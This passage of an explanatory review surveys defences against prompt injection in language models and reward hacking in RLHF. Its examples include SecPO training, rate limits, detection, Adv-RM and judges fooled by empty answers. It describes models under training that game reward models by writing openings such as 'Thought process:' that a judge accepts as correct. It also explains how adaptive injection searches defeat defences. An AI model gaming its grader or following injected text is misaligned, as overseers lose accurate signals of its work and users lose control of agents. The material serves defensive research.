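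Ordinary performance did not noticeably decline, and the model scored as well as other leading models on a public leaderboard when it came out. The team doesn't rely on training alone. When it placed a warning against revealing private data after the outside text, the strongest calendar attack succeeded in 6.2% of cases instead of 94.6%. The same warning had already limited that attack to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in this scenario came from the warning. The warning also has a drawback, because users sometimes want the model to share private data.

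### In-loop training reaches language models

The newest results come from the group behind StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. In SecPO, published in October 2026, Chen and colleagues attribute Meta-SecAlign's failure to weak, fixed training injections and a loss function that tied the model to its undefended version.

To fix the first problem, the researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on injected texts found by a search during training. For each of 19,157 examples, another language model proposed eight injected texts, and a judge model scored how far the current Llama followed each one. The highest-scoring text became the starting point for the next eight. After 30 rounds, or 240 tries, Llama was trained on the most harmful text. The full search made about 4.6 million tries and took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors.

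The second problem is in the formula. Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives answer y to the text with the injection, and let π₀(y) be the probability that the undefended model gives it. For a good answer g and a bad answer b, Meta-SecAlign minimises

−log σ( β × [ log π(g)/π₀(g) − log π(b)/π₀(b) ] )

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1 in the SecPO experiments. The loss measures progress from the undefended model, which is a poor starting point because the injection has already misled it. SecPO keeps the formula but calculates π₀ from the text without the injection. The model is then compared with one that never saw the attack.

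As an invented example, suppose the logarithms of π are −20 for the good answer and −30 for the bad one. With the injection, the undefended model assigns them −40 and −10, so it strongly prefers the bad answer. Meta-SecAlign's bracket is then (−20 + 40) − (−30 + 10) = 40, the loss is about 0.02, and training has almost stopped. Without the injection, the undefended model assigns them −10 and −60. SecPO's bracket is then (−20 + 10) − (−30 + 60) = −40, the loss is about 4, and the next update is about 55 times as strong as Meta-SecAlign's.

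The team saved the injected texts from the Llama run and used them to train Qwen3.6-27B, without searching for new ones. It measured the following attack success rates:

| Test | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, fixed attacks | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| SEP, adaptive, up to 800 tries | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, adaptive, up to 800 tries | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

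The two defences look almost equally good against the fixed attacks but differ by a factor of seven to nine against the adaptive ones. The average score on six tests of ordinary ability was 88.9% without a defence and 89.1% with SecPO. *SecOPD* (August 2026), which describes a related method, also reports a large gain on Qwen3.6-27B. An adaptive attack succeeded 9.0% of the time against that method, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign.

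SecPO's result for Qwen complicates the case against training on fixed sets of examples. The larger model also trained on a fixed set, and the examples protected it even though they came from a strong search against a different model. The strength of the examples may therefore matter more than whether they were generated against the current model, although the new loss function also contributed.

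These are the developers' own figures, and Meta-SecAlign also did well in its developers' tests. This time the tests did include adaptive attacks, including a kind not used in training. But two of the three kinds of attack tested on SEP were searches guided by a language model, like the training attack. The 8.8% on AgentDojo is 7 cases out of 80, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 17%.

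Comparisons with commercial models are even rougher. On DTaP, a set of strong fixed injections in realistic tasks, Chen and colleagues measured 7.6% for their Qwen model and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The benchmark's developers reported 8.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each model ran in different agent software, which may explain part of the gap.

### A small chance, tried many times

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

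1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 2%, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the attacker succeeds with a probability of 87%. The table gives the result for lower rates and other numbers of tries:

| Success per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 800 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 15% |

If a defence makes each try ten times less likely to succeed, an attacker can cancel out the benefit by making ten times as many tries. This is why a fixed test in which no attacks succeed proves little. If SecPO's 8.8% attack success rate after 800 tries came from independent tries on equally difficult cases, each try would succeed about once in 8,700. A single try on each of AgentDojo's 949 cases would then most likely produce no successes, as happened in the fixed test.

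In practice, an attacker's tries aren't independent. An adaptive attacker learns from failures, which makes later tries more likely to succeed. But a 2% success rate may mean that an attack always works on 2% of cases and never on the rest, in which case repeating it on a resistant case gains nothing. Meta-SecAlign showed some of this resistance. About a fifth of cases withstood 800 tries, whereas independent tries at its fixed-test rate of 2.2% would have broken practically all of them. The number of tries matters even more for reward models, which may score millions of answers from the model they are training.

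### Rate limits, detection and cost

A shop can also limit the number of tries. If sellers may change a listing only once a day, 100 tries take more than three months, and the 2,160 queries needed by the strongest attack on Gemini 2.5 would take almost six years. When the overall chance of success is small, it is roughly p × n, where p is the success rate per try and n is the number of tries, so halving the number of tries helps as much as halving the success rate. Training and rate limits therefore work well together. With 20 tries, an attacker has a 33% chance of succeeding if p is 2%, but only a 4% chance if p is 0.2%.

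A limit on attempts fails if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Sellers can open several accounts, and text developed on an open model often works on a closed one, as Xing and colleagues found. A shop that uses a publicly released model such as Meta-SecAlign gives attackers an exact copy to practise on without limit.

Detection can make each failure costly. Suppose a failed try leads to a ban with probability q. The chance that the attacker succeeds before being banned is

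p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

With p = 2% and q = 10%, this is 17%, however long the attacker keeps trying. If training lowers p to 0.2%, it drops to 2%. But if a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest edits, a seller who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once.

It is hard to detect attacks reliably while flagging few harmless texts. When Shi and colleagues set a filter for unnatural text to flag 1% of harmless texts, their best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers but not a solution.

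A detector can also learn from its mistakes. Yang, Xu and colleagues apply this to recommenders built on language models in *GuardAgent*, a paper for a February 2027 conference. Their detector is itself a language model with a list of written rules. It is given an honest text and a manipulated one, classifies one as manipulated, and is then told the right answer. After a batch of errors, it compares the manipulated texts it missed with the honest ones it wrongly flagged and revises its rules. The shop's staff can read the rules, and updating them is much quicker than retraining a ranker. Yang and colleagues report that the detector generalises better than earlier ones. However, someone still has to supply the right answers, and choosing between two texts when one is certainly manipulated is easier than finding a few manipulated listings among thousands of honest ones.

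Researchers disagree about how useful it is to make attacks more expensive. Nasr and colleagues don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of processors can overcome it in a day. Shi and colleagues point out that formal guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings, so in practice security means making attacks difficult and expensive. Much progress is still needed by that standard, since it cost less than $10 to develop a highly successful injected text against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash.

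For a shop, the economic view seems more useful because the shop can correct a ranking once it notices the manipulation, whereas a leaked passport number stays leaked. If first place is worth $500 to a seller and each try costs $1, trying is profitable on average when p, the chance that a try succeeds, is above 0.2%. Training that lowers p from 2% to 0.1% would make the attack unprofitable, though still possible.

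If one successful text works on 100 listings, however, it is worth $50,000, and an attempt pays even with a 0.1% chance of success. Shi and colleagues worry most about such reusable attacks, because an attacker can develop one with little effort and use it on many users at once. But reuse also makes the text easier for the shop to find, and training against a known attack takes few resources, as the Go experiments showed.

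## Reward models exploited by the models they train

A seller who wants to manipulate a shop's ranking has to look for an edit that works, but training can exploit a reward model without anyone intending it. Developers use the reward model's scores to train a language model, and each update changes the language model's answers. Any kind of bad answer that scores too highly therefore tends to become more common, even if the language model has no aim to deceive.

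### How training rewards a mistake

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with people comparing pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a reward model R to score the preferred answer higher. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the reward model minimises

−log σ( R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻) )

with σ as in the SecPO loss. As with text rankers, only the gap between the two scores matters. Next, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

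In the experiments of Tamber and colleagues, the language model writes four answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training compares each score with the average of the four. If the scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 1.4, the average is 0.5, so training makes the fourth answer more probable and the others less probable. The update is the same whether the fourth answer is excellent or the reward model has overrated it. If it was overrated, the language model produces similar answers more often, and these earn high scores again and become more probable still. Tamber and colleagues therefore describe the language model in RLHF as an adaptive adversary.

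Reward hacking is when a model earns higher scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes instead of by giving better answers. It is a form of ranking manipulation, because a bad answer outranks a better one. A seller manipulating a ranking starts from an existing item, so developers can copy that item's label when they simulate the attack. But a language model writes its answers from scratch, so developers who want to train the reward model on the bad ones need some other way to label them.

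### The penalty for drifting

Developers usually also penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point. They maximise

average of R(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π is the language model in training, π₀ is the same model before RLHF, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers that the model in training gives. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they drift apart.

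The KL penalty helps most against bad answers that the starting model rarely gives. If training fully optimises the formula, then for any two answers a and b to a prompt,

final odds of a against b = starting odds × e^((R(a) − R(b))/β)

Suppose the reward model gives a bad answer a score of 3 and a good one a score of 1, and the starting model writes the bad answer once for every 10,000 good ones. With β = 1, the odds of the bad answer rise by a factor of about 7, so it remains rare. With β = 0.2, they rise by a factor of about 22,000, and the bad answer becomes about twice as common as the good one.

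If adversarial training lowers the bad answer's score to 1.5, the factor at β = 0.2 is only 12, and the bad answer appears about once for every 800 good ones. A larger β would also keep it rare, but unlike correcting the reward model, it would equally hold back rare answers that are better.

### Adv-RM

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, solve the labelling problem with a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, works in rounds:

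1. Take the reward model to be defended, R₁, and another one, R₂, which may differ only in the order of its training data.
2. Train a language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that R₁ scores high and R₂ scores low.
3. Keep the answers that R₁ scores above the starting model's average for the prompt and on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly.
4. Pair each of these with an ordinary answer that R₁ scores above average. Label the ordinary answer as preferred and the adversarial one as rejected.
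5. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch.

In step 2, the language model receives a reward of R₁ − λ × R₂ for an answer that R₁ scores above the starting model's average, and less for any other answer. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12. A large λ steers the search towards answers that R₂ scores low. Suppose R₁ and R₂ give one answer 4 and 1, and another 0.8 and −2, where 0 is average. The plain difference is larger for the first answer, 3 against 2.8, but both reward models score that answer above average, so it may well be good. With λ = 10, the first answer gets −6 and the second gets 20.8.

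Nobody checks the labels in step 4, so the method works only if strong disagreement is a sign of a bad answer. To test this, the team used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. Disagreement was almost unrelated to quality among ordinary answers (a correlation of −0.05), but it was strongly associated with lower quality among answers from the adversarial search (−0.70).

People compared about 50 pairs of answers for each of three published reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. In 79 to 100% of cases, they preferred the answer that the reward model had scored lower. The overrated answers included text without punctuation and long passages with gibberish in the middle. Ordinary RLHF that ran for too long produced such misrankings in only 18 to 24% of cases.

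### What Adv-RM improves

The team stopped after two rounds because the attack no longer succeeded. That failure is weak evidence of robustness by itself, since KataGo also resisted the opponents it had trained against and then lost to new ones. RLHF is a stricter test because the language model's training searches the finished reward model for mistakes again.

With 8-billion-parameter models and real human comparisons, a language model trained using Adv-RM stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many training steps as one trained with an ordinary reward model. Two language models and a larger reward model scored the quality. In the experiment that used a stand-in for human judgement, Adv-RM only slightly raised the best quality reached during training. It mainly reduced the decline that follows when training continues too long.

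A developer who knew exactly when to stop training would therefore gain little. But the right moment is hard to recognise because the reward model's scores can keep rising while output quality falls. Human evaluation is expensive and may miss a small decline.

Adv-RM had little effect on clean accuracy. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the overall score rose from 83.3 to 84.0. Scores rose by almost three points on difficult conversations and fell by one point on ordinary conversations. The team also used RewardBench to choose which version of each reward model to keep, so a difference of less than a point means little.

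The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Results worsened with more than about 1,000 adversarial examples, and Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the examples were too similar. A simpler method, which trains the reward model on unrelated answers taken from other prompts, also did well, though it was less stable than Adv-RM. Adv-RM can also miss a bad answer that both reward models score highly, because it searches for answers on which they disagree.

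### A small gain in better answers

Tamber and colleagues need no second reward model. They applied their combined training, which had made a smaller reward model harder to fool with edits and injected text, to a reward model with 8 billion parameters. They then used it to train Llama-3.1-8B and compared the result with the same language model trained on an undefended reward model. The comparison covered 1,774 prompts:

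| KL penalty β | Defended reward model preferred | Tie | Undefended reward model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |

At the weaker penalty, the gain is less than four extra wins per 100 comparisons. It is statistically significant, but the test accounts for variation between prompts and not for chance differences between training runs.

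Gemini 3 Flash judged each pair of answers in both orders. It is also a language model, so it may share some of the reward model's weaknesses. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked one published reward model, people confirmed 83% of the errors, but a 405-billion-parameter Llama model confirmed only 24%. Human judges might therefore find a larger or smaller difference between the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

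The language model also drifted less from its starting point when it trained with the defended reward model, but this alone probably doesn't explain its better answers. When Tamber and colleagues doubled the KL penalty, which limits drift, in training with the undefended reward model, the trained model's advantage over the starting model shrank from 55.5% against 39.2% to 52.5% against 40.3%. Training with the undefended reward model still improved the answers, so there may have been little reward hacking for the defence to prevent, which would explain why its gain was small.

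A more strongly defended reward model had a higher loss on ordinary preference data than the undefended one. But the language model trained with it was preferred to the one trained with the undefended reward model, by about the same margin as in the table. Accuracy on ordinary data therefore does not fully predict which reward model will produce the better language model.

### Empty answers that earn full marks

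*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a blatant case of reward hacking. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, acted as the reward model, comparing each answer with a reference solution and giving a reward of 1 or 0. Partway through training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and wrote only an opening such as "Thought process:", which the reward model accepted as correct.

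Zhao and colleagues tried ten empty answers, some of them a single punctuation mark, on five sets of questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted them in 66.8% of cases on average, GPT-4o in 14.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 12.4%. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote did not reliably help.

The defence, Master-RM, is a form of fixed-set training. Its developers had another model write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it as incorrect. The first sentence usually only states what has to be done, so the label is rarely wrong. They added these examples to 160,000 ordinary graded answers and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the combined set. None of the ten test answers appeared among the new examples.

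Master-RM accepted the empty answers in 0.1% of cases on average and 2.9% at worst. Its accuracy on ordinary grading hardly changed compared with a judge trained only on the 160,000 graded answers, falling from 95.0% to 94.5% on one benchmark and rising from 82.5% to 84.4% on a harder version of it.

The added adversarial examples account for only a small part of the improvement. The original 7-billion-parameter model accepted 12.6% of the empty answers, and training on the graded answers alone reduced this to 1.1%.

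Developers can also change the judge's input. When Zhao and colleagues left the question out of the prompt and gave Qwen2.5-72B only the answer and the reference solution, its error rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. On more open questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs the question to grade those answers properly.

### New strings against Master-RM

Zhao and colleagues knew the ten test answers when they built their defence. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched automatically for others, considering only short strings that a language model might plausibly write. For 22 of 24 pairings of a general-purpose judge with a question set, at least one new string earned credit on more than 90% of the questions.

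Li and colleagues also tested Master-RM itself. The table gives the share of questions on which at least one string earned credit when it replaced the whole answer. The "plain judge" is the one trained on the 160,000 graded answers without the 20,000 added examples:

| Judge and strings | AIME | MATH | GSM8K | Mixed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master-RM, ten known | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.02% |
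| Master-RM, newly found | 2.25% | 9.63% | 8.86% | 2.33% |
| Plain judge, ten known | 0.00% | 0.55% | 0.00% | 0.63% |
| Plain judge, newly found | 2.25% | 10.77% | 9.18% | 2.48% |

Master-RM did much worse against the new strings than against the known ones, partly because there were more new strings and an attack needs only one to succeed. Comparing the two judges on the new strings avoids this problem. The 20,000 added examples made almost no difference on the new strings, although they had nearly eliminated errors on the known ones.

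In absolute terms, Master-RM still held up far better than the general-purpose judges. In a test with 200 questions, Li and colleagues appended the new strings to a wrong solution, and none earned credit from Master-RM. However, they had found the strings by searching other models, so a search aimed at Master-RM might find more effective ones.

Li and colleagues also used the new strings for adversarial training, and the variety of the examples mattered more than their number. When they trained a judge called Omni-Judge on a random sample of the strings, its error rate on unseen strings was 32%, compared with 30% without a defence. The rate fell to 10% when they sorted the same strings into nine types and sampled equally from each.

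### When fixed tests and training runs disagree

Li and colleagues then used a 30-billion-parameter judge to train a 0.5-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000. Five of ten runs collapsed with the undefended judge and none with the adversarially trained one. The average number of wrong answers accepted fell from 655 to 42, and the share of correct answers rose from 15.4% to 19.0%. On a second set of problems, three of ten runs collapsed without the defence and none with it.

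Most of the reward hacking was crude, and 88% of the wrongly accepted answers in the undefended runs were empty. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, exploited the undefended judge less. The judge accepted 96, 164 and 191 wrong answers in three runs, all below the threshold for collapse. The larger model could earn rewards by solving problems, so the defence may benefit capable models less. Li and colleagues did not report a defended run at that size.

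Results from two other judges show that a fixed test can be a poor predictor of what happens in training. With newly found strings, Omni-Judge gave credit on 96% or more of the mathematics questions, but training the small model with the undefended judge caused no collapse because the model never produced such strings. General-Verifier gave credit on less than 4% of the questions in every set, yet all five training runs that used it collapsed. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, General-Verifier generated the missing answer and accepted it.

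Zhao and colleagues had already found that General-Verifier accepted one of their empty answers in up to 87% of cases. The low rate in the later test may be an artefact, possibly because Li and colleagues took the judge's first word as its verdict, while General-Verifier writes out its reasoning first. A developer who relied on that test would have chosen General-Verifier over Omni-Judge. Trial training runs would have revealed the mistake, with the main experiment taking about three hours on four GPUs. However, a trial with a small model may miss weaknesses that a larger one would find.
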